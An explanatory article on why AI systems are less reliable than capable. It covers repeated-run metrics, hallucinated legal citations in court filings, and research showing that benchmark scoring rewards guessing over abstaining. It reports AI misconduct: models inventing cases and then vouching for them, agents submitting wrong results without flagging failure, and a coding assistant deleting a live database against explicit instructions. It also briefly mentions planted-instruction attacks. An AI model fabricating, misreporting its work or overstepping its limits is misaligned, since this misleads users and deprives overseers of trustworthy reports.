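# How AI systems fail, and why reliability gets less research than capability

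## What reliability means and how it differs from capability

The reliability of an AI system is how consistently, robustly and predictably it behaves, and how little damage it does when it fails. Its capability is what it can do at its best or on average. A high jumper's personal best measures her capability, while her reliability depends on whether she clears the same bar on an ordinary, rainy training day. Current AI systems are highly capable but unevenly reliable. Systems that solve hard problems also invent sources, miss easy questions, damage data that users told them to leave alone, and give different results when run twice on the same task.

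Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making have long treated reliability as distinct from average performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. In *New Paper*, written for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare a reliable system to a reliable coworker, who gets the same thing right from one day to the next, copes when conditions are poor, admits when unsure, and makes mistakes that others can fix. They use accuracy to describe how often a system fails and reliability to describe the nature of its failures.

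### Language models and agents

Most of these systems are language models, programs that produce text piece by piece. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece well. They then shape how it answers and acts, in a stage called post-training. This is roughly like teaching a new employee who has read everything in the company library how to deal with customers.

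An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running code or changing a database. Agents work over many turns and change their surroundings, so an early mistake can spread into later steps. They are also harder to test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent whose last message reads "Your flight has been booked". A test should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

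An agent can produce different results on the same task because the program usually picks each piece of text partly at random. Developers can turn this off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the program always pick the most likely piece, but results still vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. An agent's best and worst rounds differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points, and results varied no less at temperature zero. They attribute the variation at temperature zero to rounding in the arithmetic and to how servers batch requests. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and those small differences grew into different ways of solving the problem.

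### Equal accuracy, different reliability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A spelling test that gives every pupil the same 20 words is a benchmark. Accuracy is the share of all tasks that a system completes correctly. A pupil who spells 18 of the 20 words correctly has an accuracy of 90%, whether she misspelled the other two or left them blank.

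Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks several times. Agent A solves the same 90 tasks every time and fails the other 10. Agent B has a 90% chance of solving each task on each attempt, so its score in a single round will typically be within about three tasks of 90. Both average 90% accuracy, so a results table with one number per system would not show the difference between them.

Running a system repeatedly on the same task can show the difference between capability and reliability. Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Pass@5 is the right measure for a photographer who takes five pictures of the same handshake and needs one good one, while a bus driver who has to complete five scheduled trips needs pass^5.

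Agent A's pass^5 is 90%, the same as its accuracy. Agent B's is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so B fails at least once in five tries on roughly 41 of the 100 tasks. On pass@5, A stays at 90% while B reaches 99.999%. B is therefore the better agent for anyone who can easily check each result and discard the bad ones, as programmers do with automatic tests. A is safer when nobody can check the results, because its users can learn which ten tasks to do by hand.

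Pass@5 and pass^5 differ most for an agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt. That agent has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and about a 3% chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5).

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task on all of k tries, because a company that handles returns and refunds needs the same correct result every time. GPT-4o, a leading model of that year, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on one try and about 25% on all of eight tries. To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task more than k times and calculate what share of the possible sets of k runs contain only successes. If an agent solves a task in eight of ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only successes, so the task's estimated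 pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%.

Agents A and B mark the two ends of a range. If an agent's accuracy is p, its pass^k can be at most p. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that it must also be at least p^k if the attempts at any one task are independent of each other. Real agents fall in between. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 63.5% accuracy and a pass^5 of 49.1% for Devstral-2, a coding model, where the minimum would be about 10%. For DeepSWE-preview, another coding model, they measured 34.4% and 15.5%, with a minimum below 1%. The two models ran inside different software, so these figures can't be used to rank them. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has a larger collection of runs. In 83% of its sets of repeated runs, all the runs succeeded or all failed, against about 60% expected under independence, according to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026),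 which credits the count to Nguyen and Fithian. Much of an agent's failure is therefore concentrated in particular tasks, as with A, and the rest is unpredictable, as with B.

That remainder matters to anyone choosing a system. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks in which an agent operates business software. The models' pass@5 scores ranged only from 85% to 92%, but their pass^5 scores ranged from 42% to 86%. Wan and colleagues work for Postman, which sells tools for this kind of software, but they have published the transcripts of the runs.

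*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines capability only as the average success rate, and reliability only as success on every repeated run. These measures are simple to compute but too narrow. An agent that fails every task on every run has a pass^5 (the rate of success on all five runs) of zero, even though its results never vary. Pass^5 also counts a badly formatted date and a deleted file as the same failure. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures separately.

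Capability and reliability are not entirely independent. At 99% accuracy, the lowest possible pass^5 is 95%, so a system that is nearly always right can be only slightly inconsistent. But no level of accuracy determines how severe the remaining failures are.

### How small errors add up

A small error rate per step can cause frequent failures on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task. It completes a 20-step task 82% of the time (0.99^20) and a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99^100).

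The same arithmetic also means that a small gain in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show that an agent with per-step accuracy p can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. At a success rate of 50%, that is about 69 steps with 99% accuracy and about 693 with 99.9%. The gain of less than one percentage point hardly shows on a test of short questions, yet it makes the feasible task ten times longer. On this reasoning, better accuracy makes agents dependable over longer tasks, and short benchmarks understate progress.

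METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a learner driver completes half of all one-hour trips and four in five ten-minute trips without the instructor stepping in, her 50% time horizon is one hour and her 80% time horizon is ten minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 80% horizons of the models then available were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Toby Ord calculates in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant risk of error per minute would make them only about three times shorter. The wider gap could arise because the risk changes during a task, but Zhao shows that a mix of easy and hard tasks,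 each with its own constant risk, could also produce it.

The multiplication above assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. It also assumes that every step is equally risky and that the agent never repairs an error. Sinha and colleagues state these assumptions and then test them. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked for a running total as new words came in. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. The researchers then inserted false totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the models went on to make. Newer models that write out their reasoning before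 answering did not show this effect.

In Wan and colleagues' tests, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on chains of subtasks than it would have if each subtask were independent. It passed 94.9% of single subtasks, which predicts about 35% on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which did not re-check every intermediate step in a chain. Wan and colleagues' other explanation is that a model that handles the start of a chain tends to handle the rest. The figures of 82% and 37% are best read as a baseline, because recovery from errors and dependence between steps can move actual success well above or below them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also treats the formula as a baseline.

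### Wrong answers and stated confidence

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. For example, when a user asks for a small hotel's phone number, the model may give a number that has the right area code and length but belongs to nobody. The alternative is abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know."

Agents seldom abstain. Wan and colleagues gave theirs one tool for asking a question and another for reporting that they could not go on. The agents used either tool in only seven of 219 failed runs on long chains, and submitted a wrong or incomplete result in the other 212. Those chains were solvable, so stopping was not the ideal response, but the ranking gave an abstention no more credit than a failure. An error penalty, which deducts points for wrong answers, can make abstaining the better choice. In a quiz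 that gives one point for a right answer and takes one away for a wrong one, a contestant who is less than half sure does better to stay silent.

To stay silent at the right moments, a system needs a usable estimate of its chance of success. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success rate. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance. Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate a system's successes from its failures. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so her forecasts can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, if an agent reports 90% confidence after every task and succeeds at 90% of them, its confidence scores can't help users tell which tasks failed.

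### Mistakes, attacks and unwanted aims

Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's customer records. It may have mistaken the live database for a test copy. It may have followed instructions that an attacker planted in a web page. Or it may have deleted the records to serve an aim that its users do not want. The company loses the same records in each case, but better testing under ordinary conditions addresses only the mistake.

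Rabanser and colleagues limit reliability to ordinary variation and accidental faults, leaving out attacks and the question of whether a system's values match those of its users. They warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users never intended. It is not always easy to tell from outside whether a failure is a mistake or the result of such a goal. They cite a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database (the live one that customers depend on) despite instructions forbidding it. Breaking an explicit rule looks worse than a slip, but without evidence that the assistant was pursuing an unintended goal, the deletion should be classed as a mistake.

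Six cases show what such mistakes look like and where they come from. Court filings that cite nonexistent judgments show hallucination in professional work. Research on how tests award points explains why models guess when they could abstain. Wrong answers to easy questions show that success on hard tasks does not guarantee success on simple ones. Coding agents that deleted live data show how severe one failure can be once a model has tools. A language model running a shop shows how errors accumulate over a long task. Repeated runs of the same tasks measure the gap between capability and reliability, and Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved much less than accuracy.

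## Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers support an argument by citing earlier court decisions. A citation gives the names of the parties, the volume and page where the decision appears, the court and the year, so that a judge can look it up. Since 2023, judges in dozens of countries have found filings that cite decisions made up by a language model. These hallucinations are unusually well documented because judges describe them in public rulings.

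### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known case of invented citations began in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline. He had only practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal decisions, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of "super search engine".

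Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed what happened next in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline. Its answer supported his position with general remarks about the law but cited no cases. When he asked for case law, specific holdings (the points that courts had decided) and "more cases", ChatGPT made them up. It supplied summaries and excerpts, but never a full decision. Before one of his two submissions to the court, Schwartz searched for the full text of a case called Varghese v. China Southern Airlines and couldn't find it, but he submitted it anyway. He later testified that he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get.

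His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March without reading any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. Castel could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The two lawyers handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

The clerk of the appeals court named in the Varghese decision confirmed that the court had issued no such ruling. The docket number belonged to a different case, and the volume and page number belonged to yet another. The text of the decision first described a claim over the death of George Varghese, then a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Another invented decision cited itself as a precedent.

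Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. The reply was no more reliable than the original citation, because the same model produced both without looking anything up.

Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented decision. He based his finding of bad faith largely on what they did after Avianca's warning, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem then.

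### How many cases, and whose

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such rulings called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A handful of entries, from Brazil and Australia among other places, predate the Mata ruling. But Mata is the one that American appeals courts now quote, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

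Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in the database at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

The number of new cases per quarter, however, seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools, but part of it may come from delays in recording. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. The database held only 712 when that year began, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions afterwards. The third quarter would need only 86 late additions to match the first.

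Most of the people who file these citations in the United States have no lawyer. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them, or 59%, and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. The database also includes judges and expert witnesses. Charlotin's entries for November 2025 include a decision by Colombia's Supreme Court to quash a judge's order that contained false quotations, and a decision by a German court to reduce an expert's fee to zero.

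The errors take three main forms: invented cases, misstatements of what real cases decided, and false quotations from judges. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026) reports that LawDistrict, a legal services company, sorted 3,609 errors from these filings and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% were misstatements and 20% were false quotations. The balance may be shifting toward false quotations. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often appears in that form, as Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

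Penalties vary widely, and many courts only issue a warning. Among American lawyers for whom Vaquill AI found a dollar figure, the median was $3,000. The largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case Couvrette v. Wisnovsky. The database's figures mix penalties with the other side's legal fees. According to Vaquill AI, someone in the Oregon case had deleted the fake citations but left the legal claims they were meant to support, which the court called a coverup. Lawyers who are candid tend to receive smaller penalties. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in Fletcher v. Experian and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

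### A Louisiana order from May 2026

Three years after Mata, a lawyer in a personal injury case in Louisiana used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write a motion to exclude evidence. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk caught several fabricated quotations in the first draft, and that the lawyer then asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the new version without reviewing it.

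Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations in the filed version that either did not appear in the rulings cited or misrepresented them. The lawyer said he had believed Claude's output was accurate. On 18 May Edwards fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. Edwards wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse". He still granted part of the motion.

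The clerk's check had worked, but the lawyer treated the second draft as a corrected version of the first. It was new text from the same model and needed the same check. Schwartz had made a similar mistake when he asked ChatGPT to confirm its own citation. The Louisiana errors were harder to find than his because they were false quotations from earlier rulings, which looking up the case names would not have exposed.

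### Why the errors are hard to spot

Legal citations always follow the same format, which makes them easy for a language model to imitate, Charlotin told the news agency AFP. Like a real citation, an invented one has plausible parties, a volume, a page, a court and a year. Models invent citations partly because of how tests award points. True and false citations look equally certain to a reader, so the text lacks what is called discrimination when describing confidence scores.

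High accuracy is therefore little reassurance. In *LeTennier*, a lawyer pointed out that 90% of his citations were accurate, but the court still fined him $5,000 for the hallucinated ones, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. If each citation has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a brief with 20 citations has only a 12% chance of being free of errors (0.9^20). And if two of the 20 are wrong, the judge and the opposing lawyers have to check all 20 to find out which.

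Invented cases are easier to spot in longer texts. The Varghese excerpt that the lawyers submitted mixed up its plaintiffs and broke off without a conclusion, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Anyone who read it carefully would have become suspicious. Short citations are more dangerous because they contain too little text for a reader to notice such flaws.

Checking a model's citations can take as long as doing the research, depending on the kind of error. Finding out whether a case exists is quick. The Free Law Project, a non-profit for which Hicks writes, has a free page where anyone can enter a citation and see the case it leads to. Its software for developers can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Finding out whether a real case supports the argument takes careful reading, as Hicks points out, and that reading is a large part of legal research.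 A lawyer who asks a model for ten cases and then reads all ten saves only the time spent searching.

### Tools that look up real documents

One remedy is to have the software search a collection of real decisions and pass the results to the language model, which writes its answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It makes the model less likely to invent a quotation, but the search can still return the wrong decision, and the model can still misinterpret the right one.

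In the best-known test of such tools, published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put a set of legal questions to leading commercial products. The tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Even at the lower rate, a lawyer who asked ten unrelated questions would have had about an 84% chance of getting at least one answer with a hallucination. These rates describe older products and can't be assumed to hold for those on sale in late 2026.

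In a more recent test, Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, evaluated whole AI-written briefs using real court records. In part of the test, the models could search for case law. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that had since been set aside. The cases behind such errors are real, so a citation search won't reveal them, and finding them takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

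Fabrications from specialised products still reach courts too. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with a lawyer who admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw tool. Charlotin's database can't establish whether specialised tools are more reliable than general chatbots, though The Straits Times reports that its data suggest they are. By Vaquill AI's count, courts named the tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. About 57 of those named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. Nobody can calculate error rates from these counts without knowing how often lawyers use each kind of tool.

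### Whose failure is it?

Many lawyers deny that these are failures of AI. Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that models make mistakes, but that fake cases end up in court because practitioners put them there. Scott Schlegel, a judge on the American Bar Association's AI task force, told AFP that lawyers should simply do their job and read the cases. Mata fits this view well, because Schwartz had been unable to find Varghese, and both Avianca and Judge Castel had questioned the citations before he admitted anything. Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool.

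This argument establishes who is responsible for a filing, but it doesn't explain why the filing contained false text. A fake citation reaches a judge only if a model invents it and a person fails to check it, so better models and better checking can each prevent it. Warnings to lawyers had limited effect for a long time. In Canada, National Magazine (2026) counted 7 decisions that flagged fictitious cases in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in the first three and a half months of 2026, despite repeated guidance from the profession. If Charlotin is right that better models and tools explain most of the recent worldwide fall, improving the technology has helped more than the warnings did. But growing fear of sanctions could also have contributed, and his data can't separate the two effects.

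The objection is weakest for people who have no lawyer. They never took on a lawyer's professional duties, and many of them use a free chatbot because they can't afford legal help. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, calls it a scandal that these tools have failed so many of them. Some users may not have meant to consult a chatbot. Charlotin traces a lawyer's invented citations in a November 2025 British High Court case to Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears above ordinary search results.

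### What the count can't measure

The rise in Charlotin's total up to early 2026 is poor evidence that models were getting worse, because the total also depends on how many people use AI and how closely courts check filings. Both have probably grown. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer trainees said in 2026 that they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers also now know what to look for.

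A fall in recorded cases while AI use is growing would be good evidence of fewer errors per filing, provided that the fall remains after late additions to the count and that courts still catch the same share of errors. It is doubtful that they do if errors are shifting from invented cases to misstatements, which take longer to detect.

Charlotin doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem. He told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered", and a couple of thousand decisions from courts around the world in more than three years is a small number. But that count covers only filings in which a judge noticed the error and wrote about it, and nobody knows how many false quotations went unnoticed.

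## Why models guess: the scoring of tests

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented court decisions, birthdays and book titles to two causes. First, learning to predict text leaves a model unable to tell many true statements from plausible false ones. Second, developers compare models on tests that give points for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". A revised version in the journal Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), includes an experiment on four leading models. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

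"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the birthday of its co-author Adam Kalai as an example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

### How predicting text produces false statements

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Afterwards it spells almost perfectly but gets many facts wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that summarises the research, explains the difference with pet photos. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it is given enough labelled photos, but no program can learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photo, because nothing in the picture depends on the date. Spelling also follows patterns that a model can learn, whereas facts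 like birthdays have to be learned one by one.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two jobs, writing statements and sorting them. For the sorting job, imagine a pile of statements. Half are valid ones drawn from the training text, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. The sorter has to answer "is it valid?" for each. Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E possible errors, the rule is to call a statement valid when its probability is above 1/E. The error rate in writing then has a lower limit:

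error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and δ (delta) measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of its training text.

The factor of two comes from the way the pile is built. If the sorter accepts an error as valid, the model must give that error a probability above 1/E. The error makes up only 1/(2E) of the pile, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears there. If the sorter rejects a valid statement, the model must give that statement a low probability. A model that matches its training text must write low-probability statements about as often as they occur in that text. There are too few valid statements to account for all of these, so most of the low-probability statements it writes must be errors.

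If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364 (there are 364 wrong dates), so the sorter rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore gets the valid half of the pile wrong, which is an error rate of 0.5. The formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches how often a model that picks a date at random is wrong.

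The limit is informative only if plausible errors far outnumber valid statements and δ is small. Birthdays easily meet the first condition. δ is the difference between how often statements above the threshold occur in the training text and how often the model writes them. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, like a forecaster's average chance of rain matching the share of rainy days. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if the two rates differed, scaling the probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

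The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains plenty, and Kalai and colleagues expect them to make hallucination more frequent. Cleaning the text would therefore reduce hallucination but not eliminate it.

### Facts that appear once

For facts without any pattern, the theory's rule of thumb is that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

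The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* allows the model to memorise everything it has seen, so it can get those particular birthdays right. The facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many facts never appeared. Alan Turing devised this kind of estimate. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that her next sighting will be of a species new to her. Similarly, if 20% of the training facts appear once, about 20% of the questions that follow the same pattern will concern facts the model has never seen.

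In the full result, if there are N training examples and a share s of the facts appear once, the error rate is at least s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ, with 99% certainty. For birthdays, with a billion examples, δ = 0 and an s of 20%, the minimum is about 19%. With only a million examples it drops to about 8%, so "at least 20%" is approximately right only for very large collections of text. The minimum can hardly be raised, because the supplement also describes a calibrated learning method whose error rate on such facts is at most about s.

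When every fact appears many times, as with the capitals of most countries, s is zero and the formula sets no minimum. Models rarely get capitals wrong. But they often invent references to books and articles, even though authors, publishers and libraries mention the same titles repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such titles less reliably than a database would. The same may be true of court decisions, which later decisions cite many times.

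A model can also be too simple for its task. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often chose each word from only the previous two. When such a model completes "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence starting with "He", it uses only the words "out of". It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so it gets at least half of these sentences wrong. Modern models handle this easily, but they still have trouble counting letters because they process text in pieces that usually contain several letters. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts.

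### Why the theory stops at pretraining

None of this proves that a finished chatbot must hallucinate. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, but it predicts text very poorly, so its δ is large and the formula sets no useful minimum. Post-training can move a model partway toward this behavior by teaching it to abstain where its training text would have given a date. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model without hallucinations would be badly calibrated in this sense. Its stated confidence could still be well calibrated.

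Post-training reduces hallucinations but has not eliminated them. The second half of the theory, about how tests are scored, is meant to explain why some remain.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Let p be the chance that a model's best guess is right.

On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, a guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Since p is above zero for any question with a possible answer, guessing always scores better on average.

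This holds no matter how small p is. Someone who guesses at 1,000 unknown birthdays can expect two or three points, while someone who leaves them blank gets none.

If a test gives one point for a right answer, zero for a blank, and deducts L points for a wrong answer, a model with probability p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) on average by answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), a threshold Kalai and colleagues call t. The threshold is 50% when L = 1, 75% when L = 3, and 90% when L = 9. At L = 3, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. Giving t points for a blank and nothing for an error sets the same threshold. School exams have long used error penalties.

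OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini (listed there as gpt-5-thinking-mini) answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. O4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. The table shows how both models, and an imaginary model that never answers, score under different penalties.

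| Points per 100 questions | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5-mini overtakes the other model once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.04 points. But with a penalty of one point (L = 1) or more, both score worse than a model that answers no questions. GPT-5-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, below the 50% needed to break even at L = 1. Neither model was told about the penalties, so the low scores at L = 3 don't show how either would behave if it were.

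Kalai and colleagues tested the two models again, with and without an instruction to guess, which stated that only right answers earned credit. Without it, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. With it, GPT-5-mini almost never abstained. Its correct answers rose to 21.8%, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. GPT-5-mini had been less accurate in the ordinary test because it abstained, not because it was less able to answer the questions.

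The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. It was right on about 43% of the questions it answered when it was free to abstain. Once told to guess, it answered another 62% of all the questions, but the share it got right rose by only about six percentage points, so roughly one in ten of the extra guesses was correct.

### What popular benchmarks reward

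Hallucination tests that penalize wrong answers already exist, but developers and journalists focus more on general rankings. In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that appeared on four well-known rankings or were rankings themselves. The benchmarks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repair tasks), and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from dozens of fields). Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for "I don't know".

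The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports the calibration of each model's stated confidence. This is useful, but it doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that gives a false answer to every question and states 0% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated.

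The survey shows that common tests reward guessing, but not how much this influences the models people use. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose training data, methods and final versions partly by their test scores, so they tend to keep whatever raises scores. This is plausible, but OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. Developers can evidently accept a small loss on one test, though a method that lowers scores on dozens of tests at once is harder to accept.

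### Stating the penalty in the question

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose the "open rubric", a question that states how it will be marked. The question might offer one point for a right answer, zero for a wrong answer and 0.75 for "I don't know". A model can then guess freely in a quiz and hold back when errors have serious consequences, as students do when they know the marking scheme. Existing benchmarks could keep their questions and add the scoring rules.

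An experiment designed to show how scoring affects the choice of methods tested a simple way of catching hallucinations. It used SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and four leading models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it submitted the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. This can catch hallucinations because a model that has to invent a birthday often invents a different one the next time.

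On the ordinary questions, the check prevented many errors but also discarded some right answers. The table gives shares of all questions. Each model's share of wrong answers is its accuracy minus its score with a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
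| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the check, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Most people who need facts would accept that exchange, but GPT-5 and the other three models would all fall in a ranking by accuracy. A developer who cares about such rankings therefore has a reason to leave the check out.

The researchers then added the marking scheme to each question. With a one-point penalty, the check raised all four scores, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. It also helped with penalties of three and nine points. With no penalty it helped slightly, raising Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.73 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.46 to 0.47. When the rules are stated, a developer would therefore have a reason to adopt the check whatever the penalty.

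The result with no penalty needs some care because it used a different check. The question included an instruction never to abstain, so when a model's two answers differed, the researchers had it pick the better one instead of abstaining. With a one-point penalty, the original check improved scores even when the question didn't mention the penalty, raising GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. Much of the reversal therefore comes from penalising errors at all. Stating the penalty also lets a single model adapt, so it can do well under different rules.

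Telling the models the scoring rules in the question didn't make them cautious enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, and would have done better by never answering. The experiment also tested finished models, so it can't show whether years of development under such rules would produce more honest ones.

### A benchmark that deducts points for errors

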